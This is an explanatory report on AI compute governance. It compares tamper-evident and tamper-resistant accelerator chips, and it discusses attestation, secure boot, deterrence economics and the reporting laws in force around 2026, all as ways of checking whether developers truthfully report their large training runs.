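# Tamper-evident rather than tamper-resistant AI chips for law-abiding developers

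## What tamper evidence means, and which firms it is meant for

Tamper-evident AI chips are chips for training and running AI models on which tampering leaves a trace that an inspector or a remote checker can find afterwards. They need not stop a determined owner from tampering. Researchers have proposed using them to check compliance with rules on large AI training runs. Rules based on how much computation a firm uses depend on accurate figures from the firm, and the chips could supply those figures. Tamper-resistant chips go further by making tampering cost more than some or all attackers can afford. They would protect the figures better, but they are harder to build and may not be necessary for a firm that badly wants to stay within the law.

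If a developer owns 100,000 AI accelerators and must report every training run above 10^26 operations, a run using the whole fleet could reach that threshold in about 29 days. An accelerator is a chip, such as a data-centre GPU or TPU, built for the calculations of AI training and use, and an operation is a single addition or multiplication. An Nvidia H100-class accelerator performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. At 40 per cent of that speed, the fleet performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches the threshold after 2.5 million seconds. A tenth of the fleet would need nine and a half months.

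The regulator needs a truthful record of which runs took place and how large each was. The developer could falsify that record by leaving out a month's work, by entering a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations as 9 × 10^25, or by entering one run as two smaller ones. A visitor to the data centre would not be able to tell, because a hall of accelerators looks much the same whatever it calculates. Electricity readings would not be enough either, because power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

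*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for building checks into AI hardware, calls AI chips a natural basis for guarantees about AI development, because developers need many chips and the chip supply chain is highly concentrated. Chips could also report how much computation a firm has used without exposing its code or data, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

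The firm under scrutiny has the chips in its own building. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that work on chip security has mostly aimed to protect the user's secrets from outsiders. Once a chip reports on its user, the user becomes a possible attacker, with technicians on site and years of uninterrupted access.

### Four kinds of protection

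O'Gara and colleagues define four easily confused properties. The table applies them to a case where someone at the developer wants to alter one of its servers, a metal box containing eight accelerators, so that it under-reports its work.

| Property | Meaning | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof | Tampering is impossible within the abilities and budget of any relevant attacker | No laboratory can alter the accelerators or copy their secret keys |
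| Tamper-resistant | Tampering costs more than some relevant attackers can pay, but not all | Hard resin encases the circuit board, so reaching a chip takes specialist equipment and weeks of work |
| Tamper-evident | Tampering remains possible, but an inspector can notice it quickly and cheaply | A numbered seal closes the lid; a technician can open it in a minute, and the seal tears |
| Tamper-responsive | The device reacts when it detects tampering | A sensor under the lid erases the accelerators' keys when the lid opens |

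A real server could combine several of these. Tamper response always includes some detection, and an erased key is also evidence, since people will soon ask why the server can no longer sign its reports. Tamper-proofing is the strongest form of tamper resistance, and O'Gara and colleagues concede that a perfect guarantee may be hard to obtain.

Their definition of tamper evidence assumes that an inspector examines the machine in person. The idea also applies to traces in data. If somebody replaces a chip's software or deletes an entry from its records, a remote checker may be able to detect the change without anyone opening the case. A regulator monitoring 100,000 accelerators will want both kinds of trace, because it can check them remotely every day but cannot visit them that often.

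Tamper response has a practical drawback that plain evidence avoids. O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alerts could interfere with training, and that even a low rate per chip adds up in a large cluster. If each accelerator in the example raises one false alarm per century, the fleet has 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. Each one erases a key or halts a chip, possibly in the middle of a run. If a seal tears by accident, the firm has to explain the tear and perhaps host a visit.

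### Who the attacker is

How much protection the chips need depends on who might attack them. In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers distinguish three contexts. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to being discovered. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very heavily and do not care whether they are discovered.

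CNAS uses "adversary" as the computer security field does, to mean anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including a company evading a regulation. The firm in the first context is a compliance-minded developer that spends little on cheating and strongly wants to avoid being exposed as a cheat. A covert adversary will cheat if it expects to get away with it, but not otherwise.

If the developer with 100,000 accelerators belongs in the first context, it is because it has more to lose from exposure than it would gain from an unreported run. It does not lack the money to tamper, since data centres on that scale cost billions of dollars and a firm that can pay for one can also pay for a well-equipped laboratory. So the label describes how a firm behaves under a given set of incentives, and the same firm can become a covert adversary when a secret run grows valuable enough.

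In its plan for a staged rollout, CNAS calls tamper evidence a promising and relatively feasible next step that could be sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible. Later generations of chips would move towards full tamper-proofing, which would make inspections less necessary. Regulators can usually get inspectors into data centres on their own territory, but exporting countries find it much harder to get them into data centres abroad. CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop its whole proposed design, including tamper-proofing.

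A covert adversary complicates this, because it will spend its money on hiding the evidence. An inspector who looks only at seals won't catch a firm that can replace a torn seal with a perfect copy. Against such a firm, the trace of tampering must be hard to remove or forge. That requires some tamper resistance, but only for the trace, not the whole machine.

Ansari sorts attackers by their means into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and states. He expects commercial actors to attack mostly through software, for instance by modifying firmware (the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions) or disguising workloads, and he thinks current techniques can in principle deal with this. His standard for commercial actors and non-state groups is that circumvention must cost more than compliance. He reserves tamper evidence for states, on the model of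 the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of cheating but cannot make it impossible.

This is compatible with the CNAS scheme if what matters is how much a party would lose by being caught, although the CNAS scheme seems to be the reverse, with evidence suited to the mildest case. A state that has signed a treaty and wants the other parties to keep observing it behaves as a covert adversary with a very large budget, and the risk of leaving evidence can still deter it from tampering. That risk does not deter a state that no longer cares about the treaty and is openly adversarial. Designers who expect little trust between the parties therefore rely less on seals. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a design that does not rely on tamper-evident seals or hardware signing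 keys as the only layer of defence.

O'Gara and colleagues are warier of companies than CNAS is. They argue that secret evasion could bring significant economic advantages, that AI developers may have strong motives to attempt it, and that regulators will probably want strong evidence that circumvention is sufficiently costly. They also suggest that hardware mechanisms may be most valuable where nobody can trust legal remedies. By contrast, courts and fines put most of the pressure on a compliance-minded developer, so its chips only need to provide proof of tampering.

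### Hashes, signatures, keys and the root of trust

Much of that proof would be data, and a regulator needs a way to know that nobody has doctored it. Suppose one accelerator sends the regulator a short report giving its serial number, the firmware it ran, and the 1.1 × 10^21 operations it performed in March. A hundred thousand such reports add up to a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. Four ideas from cryptography explain what the regulator can check.

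A hash is a short number that a standard calculation derives from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and for a sound method nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The regulator can therefore keep the hash of the approved firmware and compare it with the hash in the report. Recording the hash of each piece of firmware as it loads is called firmware measurement.

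A private key is a long number that its holder keeps secret. It is paired with a public key, which the holder can give to anyone. The holder uses the private key to compute a digital signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that this private key signed exactly this message. If the developer intercepts the accelerator's report and changes 1.1 to 0.8, the signature no longer matches the report. The developer cannot produce a new signature that matches without the private key, which is stored inside the chip.

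The regulator still has to know that the public key belongs to a genuine accelerator and not to a program on somebody's laptop. The manufacturer can vouch for this by signing each chip's public key at the factory. The regulator must also trust the part of the chip that took the fingerprint of the firmware. The root of trust is a small part of the chip, with its own key, that every other check relies on to report accurately. An attestation is a report of the chip's identity and firmware measurements that the chip signs with such a key for a remote checker.

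Current accelerators already contain much of this technology. Drawing on research by RAND, Ansari describes an H100 that has a root of trust based on keys fused into the chip at manufacture, verifies signed firmware when it starts up, and can produce attestations. Cloud companies wanted these features to keep their customers' data separate. The features do not protect the chip's own operation against physical attack.

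A valid signature proves where a report came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is true. O'Gara and colleagues worry that an owner who copied a private key out of a chip could sign false reports that would pass every check just described. The count could also be wrong before anyone signs it. The H100 has counters that track operations, but according to Ansari its makers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. He judges that chip-level metering fit for governance still needs research and development. For both reasons, the regulator has an interest in the chip's physical state as well as its messages.

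### Reporting and licensing duties in December 2026

The rule in the running example is hypothetical, but the United States once had a very similar one. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

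The nearest equivalent now in force is the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk. The developer in the example would cross that threshold in under three days. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it, according to the July 2026 text on the Commission's *Article 52* page. The provider itself supplies the information showing that the threshold has been met, under the wording reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. If the Commission learns of an unreported model with systemic risk, it may designate the model as such on its own initiative.

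California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 and uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers it covers. Those developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents. The large ones must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's RAISE Act requires identical frameworks and transparency reports. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither state requires a list of training runs and their sizes, and a developer that trained a very large model and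 then shelved it would have no transparency report to publish.

Federal duties are voluntary on paper. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Whether a model is covered depends on a classified test of its cyber capabilities, not on the amount of computation behind it. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

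In practice, the government has gone further than the order's text. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Adam Conner recounts both episodes in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and he used the phrase "de facto" licensing again in the title of his October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026). These interventions control the release of finished models, so a developer could complete a training run of any size before facing them.

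None of these regimes is known to rely on evidence from chips. Ansari reviewed the EU, US federal and British arrangements in April 2026 and found that all of them depend on self-reported compute figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check whether the figures are accurate or developers have disclosed every relevant run. The June order, issued after his review, does not mention evidence from chips. The framework made under the order was still unpublished in October, so outsiders cannot tell what it requires.

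Chip evidence would fit most easily into the European procedure. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models include a hardware-based method of estimating training compute. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) notes that providers must keep records of how they made their estimate, for instance by tracking their GPUs. Providers currently do the tracking, arithmetic and record-keeping themselves, but signed reports from the accelerators could go into those records.

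## Why detection can be enough against a firm that fears penalties

Signed reports are worth having only if the developer leaves the accelerators behind them alone, and tamper-evident chips do not force it to. They rely on an argument about the firm's own interests, which needs all of the following to be true:

1. The firm weighs what it would gain by cheating against what it expects to lose.
2. Tampering leaves a trace that the firm cannot cheaply remove or forge.
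3. Somebody looks for the trace often enough, and the firm knows it.
4. The trace can convince a court that tampering took place and that the firm was behind it.
5. The penalty is large, and the firm has no way out of paying it.
6. Society can bear whatever harm the offence does before anyone discovers it.

Engineers can make chips that show traces of tampering, but deterrence also requires inspections and penalties, most of which have to come from regulators, legislators and courts. Even a perfect seal is useless if no inspector checks the server.

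### The condition for compliance

Leaving aside the harm to society for now, the argument comes down to one inequality. A firm that judges by average results will comply if

p × F ≥ G

A firm that cheats gains G and, with probability p, loses F, so on average cheating returns G − p × F. F is everything the firm would lose if penalized, including the fine, customers, contracts and perhaps the model itself. The detection probability, p, is the chance that the cheating is discovered and then penalized. If G − p × F is zero or less, the firm does not gain on average by cheating.

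Suppose the developer loads altered firmware onto 10,000 of its 100,000 accelerators so that they omit a secret run from their reports. An inspector or a remote checker has to find the alteration. The regulator then has to prove that it was deliberate and not a botched update, and trace it to the developer rather than to the manufacturer, a shipper or a maintenance contractor. The case then has to end in a penalty. If each figure below is the chance of that step once the earlier ones have succeeded, p is their product.

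| Case | Found | Proved | Traced to the firm | Penalised | p | Smallest F that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step strong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 1.5 × G |
| Few cases end in a penalty | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 6.9 × G |
| The same, with perfect detection | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 6.2 × G |
| The same as the second row, with twice as many penalties | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 3.4 × G |

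If punishing a firm for tampering takes four steps, and each has a 90% chance of succeeding, the chance that the firm is punished is only about two in three. If the courts are the step most likely to fail, money spent on better seals is mostly wasted.

The firm acts on its own estimate of p, the probability of being caught, and that estimate may be wrong. If firms don't know about a regulator's excellent detection methods, the regulator will catch cheats but deter very few of them.

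### Where the idea comes from

The inequality comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed, without any special theory of criminal character, that people commit an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. His p was the share of offences that end in conviction, so it already covered both finding the offender and proving the case.

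Becker also showed how attitudes to risk change the result. A risk-neutral offender responds only to the product of probability and penalty. An offender who dislikes risk responds more to a rise in the penalty than to an equal percentage rise in the probability, and the reverse is true of one who enjoys risk. People with experience of the courts commonly believed that certainty of conviction deters more than severity of punishment, and Becker pointed out that in his model this would imply that offenders enjoy risk. If the people running an AI company also enjoy risk, p × F has to exceed G by a good margin to deter them.

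Catching offenders costs the state money, but raising fines costs it almost nothing. Becker therefore found that, for offenders who are neutral or averse to risk, the cheapest policy is to push the chance of conviction towards zero and raise the penalty to match. A chip regulator can't keep replacing inspections with larger fines, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns, which caps F. A regulator that rarely inspects will also probably miss a firm that misjudges the odds and cheats anyway.

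Cryptographers developed a similar idea for secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without sharing their data. Earlier designs assumed either that participants follow the instructions but try to learn from what they receive, or that they might do anything at all. Protecting against the second kind of participant was usually too slow for practical use. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) proposed a model in between, the covert adversary, which they thought fairly described many companies and institutions that cannot tolerate the embarrassment of exposure.

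Their definition uses a number between 0 and 1 called the deterrence factor, ε. If a strategy would let someone cheat successfully with probability q, the honest party must detect cheating with a probability of at least ε × q. They then constructed a protocol that meets the definition. One party prepares several encrypted copies of the calculation, and the other opens all but one to check them and uses the copy that is left. A cheat who spoils one copy out of ten escapes this check only if the other party happens to leave that copy closed. With ℓ copies, and with each bit of input split into m random pieces to block a different attack, the deterrence factor is

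ε = (1 − 1/ℓ) × (1 − 2^(1−m))

Three copies and three pieces give ε = 1/2, and ten of each give about 0.9. At ε = 1/2, the protocol is only a constant factor slower than one that relies on participants following the instructions.

Aumann and Lindell's proof covers only the detection of cheating, and it holds however the attacker behaves, given some standard cryptographic assumptions. They argue separately that the prospect of exposure will deter companies, which is a judgement about business. They also stress that cheating can still succeed under their guarantee. The mathematics does not carry over to a data centre, because nobody can derive the deterrence factor of an adhesive seal. Regulators would have to estimate it from tests and their record of inspections.

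The first of two refinements that carry over concerns what an exposed cheat keeps. In the strictest of Aumann and Lindell's three definitions, a cheat who is detected learns nothing. They compare the weaker alternative to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. A developer exposed after a secret training run has ended still has the trained model unless the penalty takes it away. If the fine equals the firm's gain G and the firm keeps the model, its total loss F equals G, and only certain detection deters it. If the firm also loses the whole gain, F = 2G and an even chance of detection is enough.

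The other concerns proof. In *Calling out Cheaters*, Asharov and Orlandi noticed that in the original model the honest party learns of the cheating but cannot convince anyone else, since it could have invented the evidence. They had the protocol produce a certificate that any third party can check and nobody can fabricate against an innocent participant. They also calculated the detection rate needed to deter cheating. Their formula is the inequality above, with F measured as the drop from successful cheating to exposure. Suppose successful cheating is worth 1 unit more than honesty. If exposure to one partner leaves the cheat 1 unit worse off than honesty would have, detection must succeed more than half the time. If public exposure leaves it 9 units worse off, detection must succeed only more than one time in ten.

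A regulator of AI chips therefore needs evidence that stands up in court, and the developer needs protection against false evidence. A torn seal is weak evidence and could falsely implicate the developer, because anyone with access to the server could have torn it.

Asharov and Orlandi also had to deal with a cheating participant that stops responding when it sees that the next check will expose it, which leaves suspicion but no certificate to prove the cheating. Their protocol therefore makes the participant commit before it can know which check is coming. A developer could try the same escape by declaring an accelerator lost on the morning of an inspection. The law would have to count unexplained losses against the firm, because otherwise the firm could easily get rid of evidence by losing the chip.

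### Claims about past use and promises about future use

Whether evidence of tampering is enough also depends on whether the rule concerns past or future use of the chips. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) distinguish between verifying what accelerators have done and guaranteeing what they will do. They argue that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. For a guarantee about future use, the enclosure must also be able to disable the accelerator permanently before an attacker bypasses the controls or extracts the secret keys.

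The duty to report every run above 10^26 operations concerns past use, so evidence of tampering can help enforce it even if the chips keep working. If an inspector finds that somebody has opened a server, the regulator can stop trusting the reports the server has made since it last passed inspection and ask the developer to account for how it was used in that period.

Suppose the developer promises not to start any run above 10^26 operations next year. It could keep its seals intact until June, then decide that the run matters more than the promise and openly break every seal. The regulator would have excellent evidence but no way to make the firm keep its promise. Licences built into the chip have the same problem. O'Gara and colleagues describe a scheme in which a licence unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until the owner obtains another. An owner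 who can disable the meter no longer needs the licence, even if the tampering leaves evidence.

Guarantees about the future require tamper response. Petrie and Aarne expect tamper-evident enclosures to be faster and simpler to build, since they probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. They recommend these enclosures where inspectors can reach the accelerators and misuse does not need to be prevented at once. A companion report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), presents automatic enforcement as an answer to situations where ordinary deterrence fails, such as those involving terrorist groups that are indifferent to punishment or powerful states that can resist it. A listed company with a head office and a bank account is in neither position, at least while it could survive the penalty.

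### Harm done before anyone finds out

If inspectors come every 90 days and the developer starts a 29-day secret run on its whole fleet the morning after they leave, the run ends two months before they return. Evidence found on the next visit can support a prosecution, but it comes too late to stop the run. By then the firm may have used the model, sold access to it or had a copy stolen.

Ansari notes that nobody can recall or patch a model once its developer has released the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. He also describes how a developer could make confiscation less effective by training a "teacher" model above the threshold, never deploying it, and using it to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold and can be sold. A court could order the firm to delete the teacher and still leave it with much of the gain.

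The condition p × F ≥ G leaves out harm to other people, which Becker included in his measure of social loss along with the costs of catching and punishing offenders. A penalty just large enough to outweigh the firm's gain may be much smaller than the damage, and if the damage is catastrophic, the firm could not pay for it anyway. Deterrence by evidence is therefore a reasonable basis for a rule whose breach means that a government learns of a large model some weeks late, but a poor one for a rule against a training run that might itself be dangerous, because a single failure of deterrence could do unacceptable harm.

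Faster detection narrows the gap, and some of it need not depend on the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows the repeating rhythm of training steps in a building's electricity use. On simulated data, with an operator who made no attempt to hide, the method distinguished at least 96 per cent of training runs from declared inference (the everyday use of finished models), with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Of the eight ways of hiding tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work in each step was effective. It could conceal training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs.

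Detection within a day would leave a regulator four weeks to order the developer to stop. In small-scale training, the operator trying to evade detection also needed 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result. At that rate, the 29-day run would take between 56 and 106 days. However, the method separates training from inference, so it would not detect a developer that broke the reporting rule by openly training a model but understating the size of the run.

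Readings from inside the chips can be more precise. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy from usage counters that accelerators already provide, sampled once a second. The result holds only if the readings are genuine, and an operator who controls the software can forge them. The paper therefore recommends a protected way of reading the counters, signed transmission to the verifier, and secure boot for the monitoring program. A power meter outside the firm's control is useful partly because a firm that forged the counter readings would have to defeat the meter separately.

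### How hostile a domestic developer is likely to be

The argument assumes that the firm fears exposure, and experts disagree about how far to trust that assumption. CNAS distinguishes three contexts, and a compliance-minded developer belongs in the mildest. Petrie and Aarne take a harsher view, classing AI developers as covert adversaries in their analysis of domestic regulation. Aarne worked on both reports, and the later one takes the term "covert adversary" from the earlier one.

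Petrie and Aarne expect such a firm to look for methods that are hard to attribute to it. It might find or buy knowledge of firmware flaws that would look accidental. It might also tamper with a small, carefully chosen set of devices and report them lost, exploit vague wording in the rules the chips apply, or quietly change how it connects its clusters. Each of these lowers a different factor in p; for example, a deniable flaw makes tampering harder to prove, while a missing chip makes it harder to discover.

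Ansari would rely on detectable evidence of tampering only against states; for companies, he wants circumvention to cost more than compliance. The distinction rests on the attacks he expects from each. He expects companies to attack through software, where one flaw may compromise every chip in the fleet at almost no extra cost per chip, so he wants designers to close the flaws. He expects states to be capable of physical attacks that no affordable design would stop. Those attacks must be done one chip at a time, which makes them hard to carry out on thousands of chips and gives inspectors something to find.

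Both approaches fit into a slightly longer inequality. If C is the cost of carrying out the tampering, a firm complies when

C + p × F ≥ G

Ansari would rely on the cost of tampering (C) to deter companies, while CNAS would rely mainly on the expected penalty (p × F). Under Ansari's approach, a regulator pays for stronger firmware protection and depends less on inspectors and courts. Relying on evidence of tampering allows simpler hardware, but the regulator then needs regular access to the data centre and must be willing to prosecute.

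Ansari's standard, "more expensive than compliance", is enough for a firm that only wants to avoid paperwork and fees. It is not enough when G is large, as when a firm expects a secret run to put it months ahead of its rivals, because that gain could be many times the cost of complying. The standard is stronger than the evidence-based approach against software attacks, which may leave only traces that the firm can explain away. For domestic developers, it seems sensible to rely on prevention for firmware, where attacks spread easily and are easy to deny, and on evidence for physical tampering, which is slow and leaves marks.

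These authors also disagree less than their labels suggest. Ansari's summary recommends tamper-evident assurance, rather than absolute tamper-proofing, as the standard for governance hardware in general. Petrie and Aarne say that a system is secure enough when most actors, in most circumstances, would lose more than they gain by circumventing it, and they count both difficulty and detectability towards this.

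It is safer to design for a firm that would cheat if it found a way to avoid being caught, because a regulator cannot tell that firm from one that complies willingly. A firm that never intended to cheat loses little if its seals are hard to forge and it has to account for missing chips.

### Staff, purchases and courts

A large firm needs people to help it cheat, and any of them might report it. Petrie and Aarne think this risk would confine an attempt to a small number of trusted employees, although they note that dozens took part in Volkswagen's emissions deception. If each person who knows has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting the cheating, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent when five people know and 45 per cent when 30 know, so a firm that wants to cheat will try to keep the group small.

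A firm may succeed in hiding a training run from the regulator, because hundreds of engineers could work on the model without knowing what the company had reported, and a handful could alter the firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which deals with checks between states, suggests a remedy that would also work within one country. Inspectors interview employees and ask them to compare the official declarations with what they know, or to give information that should match the declarations. An engineer who spent March on a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would notice if it was missing from the list.

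According to the same study, the inspected party might retaliate against whistleblowers, or block or alter their messages. One precaution in the study is to give every employee a visit of equal length, so that a long conversation does not single anyone out as a possible whistleblower.

Legal protection for whistleblowers varies. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes some statutes that only let employees sue over retaliation and others that add a financial reward, and it identifies trade secrecy as an obstacle to disclosure. Protection for outside workers also matters in data centres, because contractors may be the ones who open the servers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats coverage of such workers as a central open question. It adds that the EU's AI Act explicitly provides for whistleblowers, including a right to complain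 to a market surveillance authority.

A developer could also leave its registered accelerators untouched and train on others that the regulator doesn't know about. Seals would not reveal this, but purchase records might. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines training runs spread over many sites and argues that financial and procurement records are well suited to exposing them, because the hardware costs millions to billions of dollars. It estimates that illicitly developing a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B would cost roughly $441 million under one proposed set of rules. Inspecting a single site could then uncover the others.

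Finally, a large domestic firm cannot easily escape the courts. It cannot move 100,000 accelerators abroad overnight, and its bank accounts, contracts and executives remain under the courts' jurisdiction. This makes a penalty more likely once a case is proved, but not certain. A government that depends on a developer for defence or economic growth may hesitate to punish it severely, and a firm that expects leniency will adjust its estimate of p.

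The people who decide to tamper may have different interests from the firm. A manager whose project is failing could save their career with a secret run while shareholders pay the fine. Penalties on individuals would bring the manager's calculation closer to the one in the inequality.

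## Secure boot and firmware measurement

The best way for a developer to make its accelerators under-report would be to change their firmware, because the developer could copy one altered file to all 100,000 chips without opening a server. Secure boot, a form of tamper resistance, stops a chip from running firmware that no approved party has signed. Firmware measurement lets a remote checker detect altered firmware afterwards, but does not stop it from running.

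### How a chip starts up

An accelerator contains several small control processors as well as the circuits that do the training calculations, and their firmware loads in stages. In a secure boot, each stage checks the next one before handing over control:

1. When the power comes on, the chip runs a short program from read-only memory. The manufacturer fixed this program in the silicon, and nobody can change it afterwards.
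2. The program fetches the first piece of updatable firmware and checks its signature with a public key that the manufacturer also fixed in the chip.
3. It compares the firmware's version number with the lowest one the chip will accept.
4. If both checks succeed, the firmware runs and checks the next piece in the same way.
5. If either check fails, the chip does not run the code. It stops, or it loads a backup copy that passes.

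Nvidia publishes little about how its chips verify their firmware at startup. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the H100's sequence from patents, forum posts and the open-source part of its driver. The GPU's read-only code, together with a separate security chip on some boards, verifies the firmware of a small security processor. That processor then verifies the firmware of the processor that manages the GPU, which verifies a third processor that handles encrypted data and wipes memory. Gu and colleagues could not establish how this last check works because it happens inside the GPU, where they could not observe it. A regulator that relied on the check would have to trust Nvidia's description of it.

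Engineers call the version check in step 3 rollback protection. If Nvidia fixed a flaw from firmware version 5 in version 6, version 5 would still carry a genuine signature, so without this check the developer could reinstall it and use the flaw. According to Petrie and Aarne, the chip keeps a number in secure memory and runs only firmware with a higher one. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* rules out a return to version 1.7.1 or earlier for customers who use its secure modes with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later. According to AMD's firmware notes, its system used to block a downgrade without sending any message, and AMD added a warning. A regulator would want to see such warnings, since an attempt to reinstall old firmware needs an explanation.

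A power cut during an update can damage a chip's firmware, so a failed check does not prove that anyone cheated. Data centres therefore need a safe way to restore the firmware. A presentation by Gupta (2025) on the secure boot process of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared data-centre hardware designs, cites the group's recovery specification and guidance from the US standards agency NIST. A chip that will not start poses little threat to the reporting rule, because it cannot contribute to a secret run.

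### Who holds the signing key

Today the manufacturer holds the private key and decides which firmware its chips will run. The developer therefore cannot approve its own firmware, but the regulator has to trust Nvidia or AMD to sign only firmware that reports accurately. That trust may be reasonable, although a manufacturer has some reason to please a customer that buys 100,000 accelerators.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that where nobody trusts the manufacturer, it may be possible to revoke its key and let the party doing the checking approve updates instead. Petrie and Aarne propose sharing that power among several parties named in advance. Their design accepts an update only if enough of those parties have authorised it, and it can require different approvals for different kinds of update.

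In the simplest version, the chip stores one public key for the manufacturer and another for the regulator, and it runs only firmware that both have signed, so neither could change the firmware alone. However, an urgent security repair would have to wait for the regulator, which would need engineers who could read the code, because signing without review would confirm only that it had received the file. Requiring signatures from any two of three parties, with an independent laboratory as the third, would shorten the wait, but the manufacturer and the laboratory could then approve firmware over the regulator's objection.

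Co-signing is also hard to add to chips already in use, because their read-only code accepts firmware signed by the manufacturer alone. The manufacturer could add a second check to a later stage of the firmware, but it could also sign another version without that check, so co-signing on these chips would still depend on the manufacturer's good faith.

### What measurement records

Measurement keeps a record of everything that loads, whether or not anyone approved it. Before a stage hands over control, it computes the hash of the next piece of code and adds that hash to a running value, R, in a protected register. Software can change the register only by this rule:

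R_new = H(R_old || H(code))

Here H is the hash function, and || means writing two values one after the other. R returns to zero whenever the chip restarts.

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses small numbers. Let H(R_old || H(code)) be the remainder after dividing by 97, and suppose three pieces of firmware have the fingerprints 41, 17 and 68. After stage 2, the register holds 43, the remainder of 4117. The last two columns repeat the calculation after the developer alters the stage 2 code, changing its fingerprint to 52.

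| Stage | H(code), original | R, original | H(code), stage 2 altered | R, stage 2 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 0041 → 41 | 41 | 0041 → 41 |
| 2 | 17 | 4117 → 43 | 52 | 4152 → 78 |
| 3 | 68 | 4368 → 03 | 68 | 7868 → 11 |

Stage 3 is identical in both cases, but R ends at 11 instead of 03. The order of the stages also affects the result, so R ends at 53 if the original stages 1 and 2 swap places.

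With such a simple H, a cheat could use a third stage with the fingerprint 60 to bring R back from 78 to 03. A real hash function rules this out in practice.

Stage 1 adds the fingerprint of stage 2 to the register before stage 2 runs, so altered code in stage 2 cannot erase its own fingerprint. It could enter a false fingerprint for stage 3, but R would already be wrong by then. The weak point is the first program, which no earlier stage can measure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that malicious firmware at this level could hide its own properties. It proposes taking apart a few chips, layer by layer, and reading the start-up code from the memory that holds it.

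### From the random challenge to the result

A regulator can use a chip's firmware measurements only once the chip reports them in an attestation. To request one, the regulator's server sends the chip a random number, called a nonce. The chip puts the nonce and its measurements into a report and signs it. Because the developer could not have predicted the nonce, it cannot answer with a report saved before it altered the firmware.

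The server must then determine whose key signed the report. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100 uses the identity key in its fuses to certify a second key, which signs the reports, and Nvidia's certificates authenticate the identity key. The chain has five certificates. The checker supplies its own copy of the last one because a compromised driver might deliver a false one. It also uses an Nvidia service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the others.

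Finally, the server compares the measurements with published reference values, the hashes that approved firmware should produce. An H100 report has room for 64 measurements, each a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The server downloads Nvidia's signed list of reference values for the driver and firmware versions in the report and checks each measurement against it. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. Because the H100 reports separate hashes rather than one running value, the server can also identify which component differs.

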